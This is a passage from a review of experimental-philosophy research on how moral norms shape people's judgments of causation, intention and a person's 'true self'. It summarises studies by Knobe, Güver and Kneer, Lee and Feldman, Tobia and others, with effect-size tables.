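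Icard and colleagues therefore let $p_A$ stand for normality, a mixture of how common something is and how acceptable it is. They have some independent evidence for this. When people say how a situation might have gone differently, they tend to mention common possibilities and also good ones, and they rate an alternative as more relevant if it conforms to a norm. But Icard and colleagues did not test whether people imagine a series of alternatives before naming a cause, and they do not specify how commonness and acceptability combine. Quillien and Lucas's formula for $p$ has no term for norms. To cover moral cases, they rely on separate findings that people more readily imagine permitted behavior in place of a violation than the reverse.

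People may imagine things this way because they often name causes in order to decide what to change. Tenants who want to keep the lights on can start with the heater that the rules already forbid, so it makes sense for them to imagine an evening when Dana obeyed. An insurer who was forecasting next winter's power cuts and knew that she never obeys would be making a mistake by doing the same. If this explanation is right, the influence of norms could be useful for deciding what to change, even though it would make for bad predictions.

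Norms can also enter through the other factor, sufficiency. The sufficiency of Dana's heater depends on $p_B$, and therefore on whether Lee's heater ought to be on. The philosopher James Woodward has argued that people prefer causes that would have the same effect under a range of background conditions. In *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions*, Knobe replies that such judgments involve people's values, because people evaluate the background conditions too. On this account, someone could call Dana the cause without wanting to blame her and still be relying on a view about what both tenants should have done.

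### Blame, accountability and responsibility

Alicke's culpable control model is a bias account. Alicke thinks that people often start from a wish to blame someone and then exaggerate that person's contribution to fit, instead of first working out what the person did and knew and then deciding how much blame they deserve.

In *How prescriptive norms influence causal inferences*, Samland and Waldmann (2016) defend the ambiguity account, according to which people interpret the question about cause as a question about whether Dana is accountable for the power cut. Her accountability depends partly on whether she knew the rule and acted intentionally. Samland and Waldmann's five experiments favor this account over the culpable control and imagined alternatives accounts.

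If the ambiguity account is right, norms should stop influencing causal judgments when the task directs attention to how the outcome comes about. *Highlighting the Causal Meaning of Causal Test Questions* reports an experiment in which norms no longer affected these judgments when people learned about the causes one trial at a time instead of reading a summary. This supports the ambiguity account but doesn't rule out the other models. People who have just watched a series of trials can compare actual cases, so norms may have less influence on which alternatives come to mind.

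Norms have less influence when the agent does not know about them. This finding does not settle the matter either, because it would be expected if people were judging accountability, but it also fits Kirfel and Phillips's explanation in terms of imagined alternatives.

Sytsma and colleagues defend the responsibility view, the competence account on which calling Dana the cause is close to calling her responsible. On this view, her foresight, wishes or carelessness can properly affect how responsible she is, but her gender or general character can do so only as evidence of those three.

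All of these views easily explain why a rule-breaker gets a higher rating when an outcome needs both people, but none easily explains why the rating falls when one person would have been enough. Billy does something just as wrong in both versions of the motion-detector story. Nor does it help to say that nobody is to blame for an outcome that would have happened anyway, because that is equally true of Billy when he has permission to be in the room, and people then rate him as *more* of a cause.

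Blame may still add to the effect of imagined alternatives. In one of Icard and colleagues' four stories, the outcome was good, because Billy and Suzy got a car started. Breaking a rule raised Billy's rating less in that story than in the others. Icard and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant to credit someone who behaved badly with a good result. The formula for necessity and sufficiency does not predict this difference, because it does not depend on whether the outcome is good.

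### Agents and tools

If the ambiguity account is right that norms affect causal ratings only because "cause" can mean "is morally responsible for," norms should affect ratings of people but not of objects. People can hold a professor accountable for taking a pen, but it would be odd to hold the pen accountable. Phillips and Kominsky acknowledge that some studies had found the predicted pattern. When an agent used an object wrongly, the agent's causal rating changed but the object's did not.

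A model based on imagined alternatives can also explain this. When someone misuses a tool, readers imagine the person acting differently. They have no reason to imagine the tool behaving differently, because it worked as it was meant to. An experimenter could prompt them to imagine that by having the tool malfunction, which would violate a norm for how it should work.

Four experiments in Kominsky and Phillips's *Immoral Professors and Malfunctioning Tools* (2019) support this reply. In the first, people's ratings of which alternatives were relevant closely matched the pattern of their causal ratings for both agents and objects. The second showed that the connection between the two ratings depended on causal structure, which blame alone would not explain. In the third, Kominsky and Phillips directly changed how relevant the alternatives were, and causal ratings of agents and objects changed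 in similar ways. In the fourth, a malfunction affected ratings of an object in much the same way as immoral behavior affected ratings of a person.

This is strong evidence against the idea that norms affect causal judgments only about agents. It is weaker evidence against the responsibility view. In five later studies with 1,393 people, readers of the story about the red and black wires tended to say that the wire that broke the norm was responsible, and even that it was to blame. Perhaps people use "responsible" loosely for objects, or perhaps "cause" and "responsible" are close in meaning. Either way, ideas of responsibility could still play a part in judgments about objects. The videos that Henne and colleagues stopped before the outcome are better evidence on whether they do.

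### Rules that have nothing to do with the outcome

The responsibility view and the bias account make different predictions about rules that have no bearing on the harm. Breaking such a rule should not make someone more of a cause if people apply a concept of responsibility properly, but it could if they simply want to blame someone who misbehaves. Güver and Kneer included the dress code and the green cap in their festival story to test this. These irrelevant rules raised causal ratings among people who saw one version of the story but hardly at all among people who saw two.

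A second story produced a similar pattern. Mark leaves trash bags outside his apartment building. Sparks from a nearby construction site set them on fire, and the fire spreads and injures several tenants. In different versions, Mark breaks a rule against leaving things near the entrance, uses gray bags when the city requires blue ones, or fails to tie the bags with a special sailor's knot. Among people who saw only one version, these breaches raised his causal rating by a *d* of 1.85, 1.08 and 0.89, respectively. Among people who compared each breach with a version that had no rule, the increases were 0.79, 0.40 and 0.13. When the rule was irrelevant, about three quarters of the people who compared versions gave Mark the same causal rating in both.

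The breaches also made people blame Mark more. When Güver and Kneer combined the single-version data from both stories and held blame constant, breaking a rule no longer had a reliable effect on causal ratings. They infer that blame raises the ratings. But people answered the causal question before the blame question, and the same results could arise if their causal judgments led them to blame Mark, or if both answers expressed a single judgment of responsibility.

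A defender of the responsibility view could say that someone who ignores small rules seems careless in general. If so, people should also think he could have foreseen the accident. Güver and Kneer tested this with 960 new readers of the trash-bag story and 680 readers of a story in which Mark is firing at an outdoor range. A boar frightens Lauren, a hiker nearby, and she tumbles down a hill into the path of his bullet. Before learning that anyone was hurt, some readers rated whether Mark could have foreseen injuries. The table shows how much each breach raised their ratings compared with a version without a breach, as a *d*.

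| What Mark does | Mark caused the harm | Mark could have foreseen it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves bags near the entrance | 1.25 | 0.79 |
| Uses gray bags instead of blue | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Does not tie the sailor's knot | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Shoots while the range is closed | 1.67 | 0.50 |
| Shoots without gloves and glasses | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Brings chips and a soft drink | 0.57 | −0.11 |

The irrelevant breaches made Mark seem more of a cause without making the accident seem more foreseeable, except to readers who rated foreseeability after learning about the harm. Güver and Kneer attribute this exception to hindsight bias, the tendency to find an event more predictable once it has happened. In the earlier stories, breaking an irrelevant rule also did not reliably lead readers to think that Mark knew the injuries would happen or wanted them to. It is hard to see what else about his state of mind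 could justify the higher causal ratings.

Güver and Kneer think that these results also count against models based on imagined alternatives, because Mark's cigarette would still have set the powder on fire if he had worn a shirt to the festival. This objection is weaker than it looks, because these models depend on what people imagine, and Güver and Kneer did not ask participants about that. The rule at the shooting range forbids people to *use the range* without gloves and glasses. A reader who imagines Mark obeying it might picture him putting on the gloves, but might also picture him not shooting at all, in which case Lauren is unharmed. Similarly, a reader might imagine Mark being turned away at the festival gate because he is in his underwear. The chips and the sailor's knot are much harder to explain this way, and bias is the more plausible explanation there.

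Rules that do bear on the outcome are a problem for the bias account. The ban on smoking and the rule about the entrance still had a sizable effect when people saw both versions. About two thirds of those who compared the smoking versions gave Mark different causal ratings, as did nearly 60% of those who compared the entrance versions. Güver and Kneer reply that some biases survive comparison. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people still chose differently depending on whether options were described as "lives saved" or "lives lost," even after seeing that their choices were inconsistent. The effects of these rules may be biases of that kind, but if a bias can either vanish or survive when people compare cases, comparing cases is a weak test for bias.

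They also doubt that the ambiguity account can explain the remaining effect, since people would have to read "cause" in two different ways on rating scales printed one below the other. But people could read it as "is accountable for" on both scales, and someone who smokes despite a ban may well be more accountable for a fire than someone who smokes where it is allowed.

Güver and Kneer's results make it likely that disapproval inflates causal ratings, especially when people see a single story. Disapproval cannot be the whole explanation, because breaking a rule lowers the rating when either factor alone is enough to cause the outcome. An experiment could separate the effect of disapproval from that of imagined alternatives by adding an irrelevant rule to such a story. For example, either of two smokers' cigarettes could have been enough to set off the powder, and one smoker could have refused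 to wear a green cap. A wish to blame him should still raise his rating, whereas imagining alternatives should leave it unchanged, or lower it if people picture him staying at home.

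## Deciding which traits belong to a person's true self

In most of the experiments on intention and cause, participants connect a person more closely with an outcome if the person did something bad or forbidden. They say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and that the professor caused the problem with the pens. But when participants judge who someone really is, they tend to connect the person more closely with good behavior than with bad.

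The true self is what people take a person to be deep down, as opposed to everything the person thinks, wants and does. In *The True Self*, Strohminger, Knobe and Newman give the example of Ebenezer Scrooge in *A Christmas Carol*. The miser and the cheerful benefactor are both Scrooge, but readers tend to think the benefactor is the real one. Similarly, an addict may want a drug and also want to stay sober. Both desires belong to the self as a whole, yet people usually regard one as more authentic.

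Personal identity over time is a separate question, about whether someone today is the same individual as someone in the past. Scrooge still owns his business on Christmas morning, whichever version of him is the real one. But people's views about the true self seem to influence their judgments of identity too.

### Changes for better and for worse

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) ran three studies of how moral judgment affects ideas about the true self. In the first, 130 people read twelve short stories, each about someone "different from you in almost every way" whose behavior or preferences had changed. Four changes were morally good, four were morally bad, and four were neutral, such as switching from one kind of computer to another. The moral changes came in matched pairs, so some people read that Omar used to mistreat ethnic minorities but now treats them with respect, and others read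 the reverse.

Participants chose whether the character's new behavior came from his true self ("the deepest, most essential aspect of his being"), his surface self ("the things that he learned from society or others") or neither. They also rated, from 1 to 9, how true he was now being to the deepest aspects of his being. On both measures, they linked the true self more strongly to good changes than to bad ones.

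The experimenters had decided which changes were good, so this study could not show whether people were relying on their own values. The second study used changes that liberals and conservatives judge differently. Its 201 participants read eight stories. In four, someone moved toward conservative values, such as from atheism to religion or from promiscuity to monogamy, and in the other four toward liberal values, such as from sexism to treating men and women equally. Participants rated how much each change was due to a true self that had always drawn the person in that direction. Liberals gave higher ratings to the liberal changes and conservatives to the conservative ones, although the differences were small.

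### Mark's feelings and Mark's beliefs

The third study used two stories about a man whose feelings conflict with his beliefs. *Good Selves, True Selves*, by Faraci and Shoemaker, reproduces both stories and reports the main percentages. In one story, Mark is an evangelical Christian who believes that homosexuality is wrong. He teaches a seminar on resisting same-sex attraction but is attracted to men himself and says so openly. In the other, Mark is a secular humanist who believes that homosexuality is perfectly acceptable. He teaches people to resist negative feelings about same-sex attraction but has such feelings himself.

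Liberals and conservatives each read one of the stories. They could say, among other things, that Mark's feelings expressed his true self while his beliefs were peripheral, or that both expressed it.

| Story | Readers | Only his feelings | Both his feelings and his beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian who is attracted to men | Liberals | 57% | about 30% |
| Christian who is attracted to men | Conservatives | about 26% | about 42% |
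| Humanist with negative feelings about same-sex couples | Liberals | 38% | 43% |
| Humanist with negative feelings about same-sex couples | Conservatives | 68% | about 20% |

Liberals were more willing to set Mark's beliefs aside when those beliefs condemned homosexuality, and conservatives were more willing to do so when the beliefs approved of it. A general view that feelings are more authentic than beliefs can't explain this result, because then it should not have mattered which story people read. Nor can the result come from liberals trusting feelings and conservatives trusting convictions, because then each group would have given similar answers about both men.

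Most participants in both groups, about 68% of conservatives and 87% of liberals, counted the Christian's attraction to men as part of his true self, alone or together with his beliefs. The groups differed more over whether only the attraction counted. Summaries of this study sometimes exaggerate the disagreement. Strohminger and colleagues, for example, say that liberals think homosexual urges are part of the true self and conservatives think they are not.

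Liberals and conservatives also disagree about facts, not only about morality. A liberal may be more likely to think that sexual orientation is inborn and that disgust at same-sex couples is learned, while a conservative may think the reverse. Someone who thinks the true self is whatever a person is born with could reach the liberal or the conservative answer without judging anything good or bad. The study does not rule out this explanation.

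### A replication with 803 people

Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the first two studies with 803 Americans. They left out the study about Mark, partly because it involved religion. Their paper was a registered report, meaning reviewers approved the plan in advance. Chambers (2025), in *Successfully replicating positive evaluations of our "true selves"*, confirms that none of the data existed before that approval.

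Both results replicated. The table gives the size of each effect as partial eta squared, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Partial eta squared runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the variation in answers associated with one factor, after excluding variation explained by the other factors in the analysis.

| Effect | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Good, bad or neutral change, on the choice of true self | 0.39 (0.25 to 0.51) | 0.20 (0.16 to 0.23) |
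| Good, bad or neutral change, on the nine-point rating | 0.33 (0.19 to 0.45) | 0.22 (0.15 to 0.25) |
| Match between the reader's politics and the change | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.11) | 0.35 (0.29 to 0.41) |

The effect of good and bad changes looks much smaller in the replication, probably mostly because the two studies calculated effect size differently. The reported degrees of freedom imply that Newman and colleagues used a multivariate test, which tends to give larger values, and that Lee and Feldman did not. Lee and Feldman's other statistics imply that a multivariate test would have given at least 0.34 for the choice and 0.31 for the rating.

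The effect of politics was almost nine times as large as in the original study. On the nine-point scale, liberals gave the liberal changes an average of 6.11 and the conservative changes 4.89, while conservatives gave the liberal changes 5.57 and the conservative changes 6.63. One reason may be that 171 people described themselves as independent or "other," options that the original study did not offer, so the remaining liberals and conservatives may have held firmer views. Lee and Feldman also asked after each story whether the change was liberal or conservative, which could have encouraged people to answer the next one along party lines. American politics may also have become more divided between the two studies.

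Lee and Feldman's replication results are evidence against the stronger claim that people attribute bad changes to the surface self. On average, participants chose the true self for 2.72 of the four good changes, 2.14 of the four bad ones (more than half) and 1.46 of the four neutral ones. Their separate ratings of the surface self, from 0 to 100, averaged almost the same for good changes (47.4) and bad ones (47.6).

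The results also varied a great deal between stories. When the change concerned alcoholism, 65% chose the true self if it was for the better and 35% if it was for the worse. The pattern reversed for a boss, with 44% choosing the true self for a good change and 59% for a bad one. For a romantic partner there was no reliable difference. Even in the boss and partner stories, people rated good changes higher on the nine-point scale. The definition of the surface self may have complicated the choice, since it mentions things learned from others, and someone can learn to be a better boss without thinking that the improvement is superficial. Some participants also complained that the stories did not explain why anyone had changed.

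### Misanthropes and three other countries

In *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues tested whether only optimists, or only Americans, believe that people are good deep down. They first gave 280 Americans either six stories about people who had become better or six about people who had become worse. Some participants rated whether each new behavior was true to the person's deepest self, and others rated whether the person would go back to the old behavior. Everyone then completed a misanthropy questionnaire, with statements such as "You cannot be too careful in your dealing with people."

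Misanthropes were more likely than others to predict that a reformed character would relapse, but they were no less likely to see good changes as expressing the true self. Even the 39 most misanthropic participants saw good changes as more expressive of the true self than bad ones, rating them 5.92 and 4.10 out of 9. They seem to have expected people to behave badly without thinking that bad behavior showed who they really were.

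Some participants might have taken "true self" as a compliment, so De Freitas and colleagues ran another experiment that never used the phrase. Participants read about a professional assassin or a robber who makes a decision and is then swayed into doing the opposite. In earlier research, people were more likely to call this weakness of will when the person gave in to a bad impulse than to a good one, and beliefs about the true self helped to explain the difference. Misanthropy again affected participants' predictions about what the character would do but not their judgments of weakness of will.

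De Freitas and colleagues then gave the twelve stories to people in the United States, Colombia, Singapore and Russia. Psychologists often say that Americans think of the self as independent and centered on private traits, while people in the other three countries think of it as more interdependent and centered on relationships. The participants' descriptions of themselves fit this pattern. Yet in all four countries, participants saw more of the true self in good changes than in bad or neutral ones, and the effect was similar in size.

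These samples are less varied than the list of countries suggests. The participants outside the United States were recruited at public universities and were 21 to 25 years old on average. In Singapore, 68 of the 170 participants failed an attention check. Strohminger and colleagues cite broader evidence from Hindu Indians and Buddhist Tibetans, who regarded moral traits as more central to a person than other mental traits. The Tibetans did so even though their religion explicitly denies that the self exists.

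### Becoming a different person

People may see improvement as becoming oneself and decline as losing oneself. The philosopher Kevin Tobia tested this with the story of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who survived an iron rod through the head in 1848 and is said to have become coarse and unreliable. Tobia wrote two versions, one in which the accident changes Gage for the worse and one in which it changes him for the better. In both, a character named Art thinks Gage has changed in some respects but is still the same person, while another named Bart thinks the man after the accident is someone else. Participants rated whom they agreed with, from 1 (Art) to 7 (Bart), and leaned more toward Bart when Gage had changed for the worse.

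Tobia introduced Art and Bart because "he's not the same person" is often just a way of saying that someone has changed a lot. Their disagreement makes the question about identity clearer, although some participants may still have used the scale to express how shocking they found the change.

The result also matters for philosophers who use imagined cases to study identity. In one by Derek Parfit, a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals plans to give away the land he will inherit. He makes his wife promise to hold him to the plan even if he later changes his mind. When he does, she may feel that she owes her loyalty to the young man and that her middle-aged husband cannot release her from the promise. Philosophers have taken the case to show that a large enough change can break personal identity. Tobia suggests in *Gauging Personal Identity*, an essay for the London School of Economics,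 that readers may find the case convincing partly because they see the loss of those ideals as a decline.

Medical decisions can raise the same problem. *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics*, another paper by Tobia, argues that people should consider how improvement and decline affect their judgments of identity, because many hard decisions involve treatments that enhance the mind or diseases that damage it. For example, a family may have to decide whether instructions a woman wrote while healthy should bind her after dementia has changed her. If her relatives think the decline has made her a different person, they may treat her current wishes differently from those of a patient whose character has improved.

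The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium* on that paper includes an explanation that doesn't require a belief in a good true self. Virtue takes long practice, whereas bad behavior can come either from an established character or from giving in to whatever seems fun at the moment. A considerate woman who suddenly does as she likes may not have acquired a selfish character. William Hirstein similarly suggests that Gage may have lost the capacity for rational control, which Hirstein considers essential to being the same person. On these accounts, people respond to a factual difference between typical improvements and typical declines. These accounts might explain some of Tobia's result, but they don't explain why liberals and conservatives disagree about the same change.

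When Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols asked people which changes would most alter who someone was, people put changes in moral traits ahead of changes in memory, perception, preferences and other aspects of personality. People also chose moral traits most often when asked what would remain if a soul moved to another body. Philosophers since John Locke, by contrast, have often tied identity to memory, as Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) point out.

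Strohminger and Nichols then surveyed friends and relatives of people with degenerative diseases. Those who knew patients with frontotemporal dementia, which mainly damages moral behavior, reported more change "deep down" than those who knew patients with Alzheimer's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affect memory and movement respectively. Whether a patient still seemed like the same person depended almost entirely on whether their moral capacities had survived. Unlike readers of a story, these people had watched a real person change. But a husband who loses his kindness also treats his wife differently, so she may partly be reporting the loss of their relationship.

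People's own values also affect these judgments. According to Strohminger and colleagues, people who score above average for psychopathy do not rank morality first when they judge whether someone is still the same person. This fits the idea that people assign the traits they value to the true self. Misanthropes are different because they still value goodness but doubt they will see much of it.

### Good essences, wishful thinking and charity

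One explanation of these findings is that people think each person has an essence, a hidden and lasting nature that makes them who they are, and tend to see essences as good. The same tendency appears with things other than people. De Freitas and colleagues describe an experiment about a nation with good laws in some regions and bad laws in others. Participants tended to say that the good laws reflected the nation's true essence. The Experimental Philosophy Blog gives the example of an academic paper with one valuable idea and a lot of pointless material. Readers are likely to say that the paper is really about the valuable idea.

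Another explanation is wishful thinking, since believing that others are good deep down might make people happier or more trusting. Strohminger and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the pattern, because people also think that a conference keeps more of its identity when it improves than when it gets worse, and few people need to believe that conferences are good deep down. They add that people usually judge themselves more generously than they judge others, yet see everyone's true self as good. However, Lee and Feldman found some self-flattery in judgments of the true self too. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the goodness of their own true self at 82.8 and the average person's at 71.8.

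The idea of good essences does not yet explain why people see the true self as mainly morally good, rather than good in other ways. Strohminger and colleagues suggest that people may regard morality as the purpose of human life, much as they define a tool by its function, or that moral traits stand out because social bonds depend on them. If the idea of good essences is right, it might also explain other judgments. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, apply it to judgments about whether people are happy and what they value.

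Faraci and Shoemaker think people are giving others the benefit of the doubt. They asked 307 people about Tom, a white racist who sees a Black man fall in the street. Tom either spits on the man or helps him up. In some versions Tom's family brought him up to respect everyone, and in others he grew up on an isolated island where he was taught racism. Participants thought spitting expressed his true self less if he had grown up on the island, but helping expressed it no less. Differences in these ratings partly accounted for differences in how much they blamed or praised him.

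Faraci and Shoemaker argue that other results do not fit the idea of a good true self, even though this one looks like further evidence for it. The Tom with the better upbringing received much more blame for spitting (about 6.6 out of 7) than praise for helping (about 4.3). People also call the chairman's harm intentional but not his help. Faraci and Shoemaker say that if people assumed everyone was good deep down, they would connect Tom and the chairman more closely with their good actions. Faraci and Shoemaker conclude that people excuse bad behavior when something outside the person can explain it, such as a bad childhood or overwhelming emotion, and that the chairman has no such excuse.

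The objection is weaker than it seems. Tom acts on his beliefs when he spits and against them when he helps, and in the story he would usually have spat. A single act out of character is poorer evidence of who someone is. Blame and praise are also hard to compare on separate scales, and the experiments about the chairman did not ask about his true self.

The benefit of the doubt could still explain part of the effect. This explanation works less well for misanthropes, who seem unlikely to give strangers the benefit of the doubt, and for the story about Mark, the Christian who is attracted to men. Faraci and Shoemaker suggest that conservatives excuse Mark's attraction as an unruly emotion, while liberals excuse the attitudes he has failed to overcome as the result of his upbringing. But readers must already think that something in Mark is bad before they look for an excuse for it, so even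 on this account their values help determine which part of him they see as his true self.

Excusing only bad behavior can also lead people to overlook how much good behavior depends on circumstances. Cognition and Culture's *The true self and the situation* discusses a 1973 experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson, in which students at a theological seminary passed a groaning man on their way to give a short sermon. Students with plenty of time were six times as likely to help as students who were late. The situation mattered equally for both groups, since each would probably have behaved like the other if their schedules had been swapped. Yet people might blame the late students' callousness on the hurry while crediting the others' help to their kindness.

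The same article reports that people's moral views predict when they explain an action by the person's situation. People who thought abortion was evil were more likely to say that a woman had one because her boyfriend had left her, while people who thought it permissible were more likely to say that the cause was something about the woman herself. These results were unpublished at the time, and the article gives no figures.

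### Whether a fact could settle the disagreement

Knobe based the story about Mark on a real person, Mark Pierpont, who had promoted the idea that gay people could overcome their desires. The Dish's *The True Self* (2011) quotes Knobe's view that deciding which part of Pierpont is real involves a judgment about what kinds of life are worth living. It also quotes a reply by the commentator Noah Millman, who thinks that for Pierpont himself, the real man is the one in conflict, and that both the desire and the wish to suppress it come from him. Many participants agreed with Millman. "Both" was the most common reported answer among conservatives who read about the Christian and among liberals who read about the humanist.

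Philosophers have proposed value-free tests that might decide the matter. Some hold that the deep self consists of what a person desires or cares about, which would favor Mark's feelings. Others hold that it consists of the person's considered judgments about what is good, which would favor his beliefs. Shoemaker accepts both. All these theories treat the Christian and the humanist alike, because none depends on whether homosexuality is wrong. Readers treated the two men differently, so none of the theories describes how people ordinarily use the idea of a true self, though one could still be the best account of responsibility.

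Knowing what Mark will do next would not settle the question either. A misanthrope can expect a reformed man to relapse and still think the reform showed who he really was. Strohminger and colleagues conclude that the true self is a fiction, though perhaps a useful one, because people's views of it depend on their own values and no observation seems able to refute those views. The second reason is stronger. The first is not enough by itself, because people's politics also influence their beliefs about climate change, which is real.

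Someone who thinks that moral questions have correct answers could still resist the conclusion. If the ordinary idea of the true self includes being good, liberals and conservatives are partly arguing about ethics, and whoever is right about the morality of homosexuality is closer to being right about Mark. There would then be a fact about his true self, though it would depend partly on moral values.

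Questions about intention and cause differ from questions about the true self because they still include a factual question after the evaluation is removed. People who disagree about whether Dana caused the power cut can still ask whether the fuse would have blown without her heater, and people who disagree about the chairman can ask what he foresaw and what he was trying to achieve. Readers of Mark's story already know what he feels, believes and does. They could ask which of these came first, which would be harder to change, or which he would keep if he could choose, but those questions may have different answers, and the ordinary idea of a true self doesn't determine which question matters.

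A norm can affect judgments of intention even when readers reject it, as the story about the Nazi law suggests. Judgments about the true self follow the reader's own values more closely. When Lee and Feldman asked how well each change fitted social norms, the answers correlated only weakly with true-self ratings (0.30 at most).

People are therefore less likely to agree about Mark, the Christian, than about the chairman, who most people say caused harm intentionally. Among liberals, 57% said that only Mark's feelings expressed his true self, while conservatives had no majority answer. The most common answer in a survey could depend on the proportion of liberals in the sample.

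## Knowledge, happiness, freedom and the search for one explanation

Moral views affect answers to several other descriptive questions. Wesley Buckwalter asked several hundred undergraduates whether the chairman *knew* that the new program would harm (or help) the environment, on a scale from −3 ("didn't know") to 3 ("knew"). *Evaluative Effects on Knowledge Attributions* reports averages of 2.25 for harm and 0.91 for help, even though both chairmen hear about the side effect before approving the program.

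*True happiness* (Jonathan Phillips and colleagues, 2017) studied judgments of happiness using stories such as one about Sarah, a nurse at a children's hospital who feels good almost every day and is highly satisfied with her life. In one version she gives the children vitamins, and in the other she secretly poisons them. *Taking the Morality Out of Happiness* (Kneer and Haybron, 2023) reports that across three such pairs of stories, agreement that the character was happy averaged 6.34 out of 7 for good characters and 5.44 for bad ones. The analysis excluded participants who denied that the character felt good and was satisfied.

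A story about freedom produces a much larger difference. A captain in a storm can save his ship only by throwing something heavy overboard. Phillips, Luguri and Knobe gave this story to 400 people in *Unifying morality's influence on non-moral judgments*. Agreement that the captain "was forced" to act averaged 5.56 out of 7 when he threw his wife's expensive cargo overboard and 2.54 when he threw his wife overboard. They also repeated the study of Dr. Bennett and his dying patient, on a scale from 1 (he "allowed" the man's life to end) to 7 (he "ended" it). The average was 3.01 when Bennett was thinking of the man's dignity and 4.54 when he despised him.

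Knobe and Roedder studied what people value, using a character named Jim. In one version, Jim believes in racial equality but sometimes feels an unwanted pull toward discrimination. In the other, he believes in discrimination but has an unwanted pull toward equality. Newman and colleagues repeated the study with 54 students, on a scale from 1 (strong agreement) to 9 (strong disagreement). Students agreed more that Jim values equality (an average of 4.41) than that he values discrimination (6.63).

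A single explanation of these judgments has to account for two opposite patterns. People connect the chairman, the captain and the doctor more closely with what they do when it is bad, but are more willing to count Jim's urge as one of his values when it is good.

### Alternatives that seem relevant

Phillips, Luguri and Knobe propose a single explanation for the effects on freedom, cause, doing versus allowing, and intention, which is that moral judgment changes which alternatives to the actual events seem relevant. If a man insults a homeless person, it seems relevant that he could have helped instead, but if he helps, it seems pointless to mention that he could have insulted the person. People then compare what happened with the relevant alternatives, and how they do so depends on the concept they are applying.

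To decide whether the captain was forced, people consider whether keeping his wife on board was a real option. To decide whether a professor caused a shortage of pens, they consider what would have happened if he had not taken one. They similarly judge whether a doctor ended a life. When they judge intention, they compare the agent's attitude with others he could have had, much as in Pettit and Knobe's model.

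People can think of an alternative without seeing it as relevant. For example, a disastrous presentation would not have taken place if the earth's gravity had vanished. People can imagine that if asked, but they would not say that gravity caused the disaster.

To measure relevance, Phillips and colleagues described a conversation in which Sam says that the captain could have decided not to throw his wife (or the cargo) overboard, and Alex objects that this is not the relevant alternative. The researchers converted people's agreement with Alex into a relevance score, which averaged 5.72 out of 7 for the wife and 3.43 for the cargo. The other three stories showed the same pattern, and relevance statistically accounted for part of the moral effect in each. But judgments of force also accounted for part of the difference in relevance, so the analysis could not establish which came first.

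Phillips and colleagues therefore tried to make alternatives more relevant without changing anything moral. Using the neutral versions of the stories, they asked some people to write about what else the captain, professor or doctor could have done, and others just to summarize the story. The intention story was about a chairman whose program would make the company's customers slightly older. Some people imagined that he had wanted to avoid this, and others that he had wanted to bring it about. The table gives the size of each effect as *d*.

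| Judgment | Effect of morality on the judgment | Effect of morality on relevance | Effect of the imagining task on the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The captain was forced | 2.00 | 1.25 | 0.46 |
| The professor caused the problem | 1.56 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| The doctor ended the man's life | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| The chairman acted intentionally | 3.21 | 1.21 | 0.32 |

The task changed all four judgments in the expected direction, but its effect was only between a tenth and two fifths as large as that of morality. People who had written about what else the professor could have done still tended to deny that he caused the problem (3.04 out of 7). Phillips and colleagues had expected a weaker effect, and a few minutes of writing may not change people's sense of what is relevant very much.

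In a final experiment, all 250 participants imagined an alternative, but some alternatives were more relevant than others. Participants read about Martin, a college football player who fails chemistry after Professor Smith gives the same lectures he has given for ten years. Some wrote about what would have happened if Smith had made the lectures clearer and held extra office hours, and others about what would have happened if he had added 30 points to each of Martin's grades and nobody else's. People who imagined the extra points were more likely to write that Martin would have passed (77%, compared with 58%), yet they agreed less that Smith was part of the cause of Martin's failure (1.50 out of 7, compared with 2.36).

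Another possible explanation for this result is that imagining what a conscientious teacher would have done makes Smith look lazy, whereas imagining him rigging the grades makes him look honest. In *Resituating the Relevance of Alternatives for Attributions*, Sytsma (2023) makes a similar objection to the writing task. Thinking about what else the professor could have done may lead people to think worse of him and so rate him as more of a cause. When Sytsma tested both explanations with the same task, the results favored his. If he is right, the task does not show that relevance affects causal judgments directly.

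Machines make a better test, because people are unlikely to condemn a lever morally. In the vending-machine study by Phillips and Kominsky, people singled out the professor as the cause when he broke a rule and the lever when it malfunctioned, and judgments of relevance followed the same pattern. In another of their experiments, a gardener used a fertilizer that the owner did not want. Judgments of cause and relevance correlated at 0.65 for questions about the gardener but only 0.28 for questions about the chemical. So the account works for objects too, though the link between these judgments is not always strong.

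Judgments about good outcomes show that the relevance of an alternative depends on more than morality. The reversal that Houlihan and colleagues found suggests that bad alternatives do not always seem irrelevant. If they did, someone who acted properly and brought about a good result would get little causal credit. When someone prevents a disaster, the disaster is presumably a relevant alternative even though it is worse than what happened. Phillips and Knobe give a broader account in *The psychological representation of modality*. They argue that judgments about physical law, morality and probability often have the same effect because all three influence how people think about possibilities.

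The account also implies that people with different values will find different alternatives relevant. The study of pro-life and pro-choice participants fits this. But the Nazi law is as much of a problem for this account as for Pettit and Knobe's model, unless a legal rule can make an alternative relevant even to people who despise the rule.

Phillips and colleagues do not claim to explain everything, and they leave knowledge and happiness to future research. They also doubt that alternative possibilities could explain a finding by Ames and Fiske. Participants in that study all read about the same expenses, but they estimated a higher total when the person responsible seemed more blameworthy.

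### A good self behind bad behavior

Newman and colleagues attribute a different group of effects to the belief that everyone has a good true self. People who hold this belief would count Jim's urge toward equality as part of his true self, and therefore call it one of his values, but they would not count his urge toward discrimination. They would also suspect that someone who seems content with a bad life is dissatisfied deep down.

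Four experiments repeated earlier studies and added a question about the true self. The students who read about Jim agreed more that his true self drew him toward equality than toward discrimination (4.07 and 5.63, where lower numbers mean more agreement). Their ratings for his beliefs and for his feelings were similar across the two versions.

In the second experiment, 161 people rated characters with good lives as happier than characters with bad ones (6.25 versus 5.21 out of 7). They were also less likely to think that the characters with good lives felt very differently about their lives deep down (3.93 versus 5.35).

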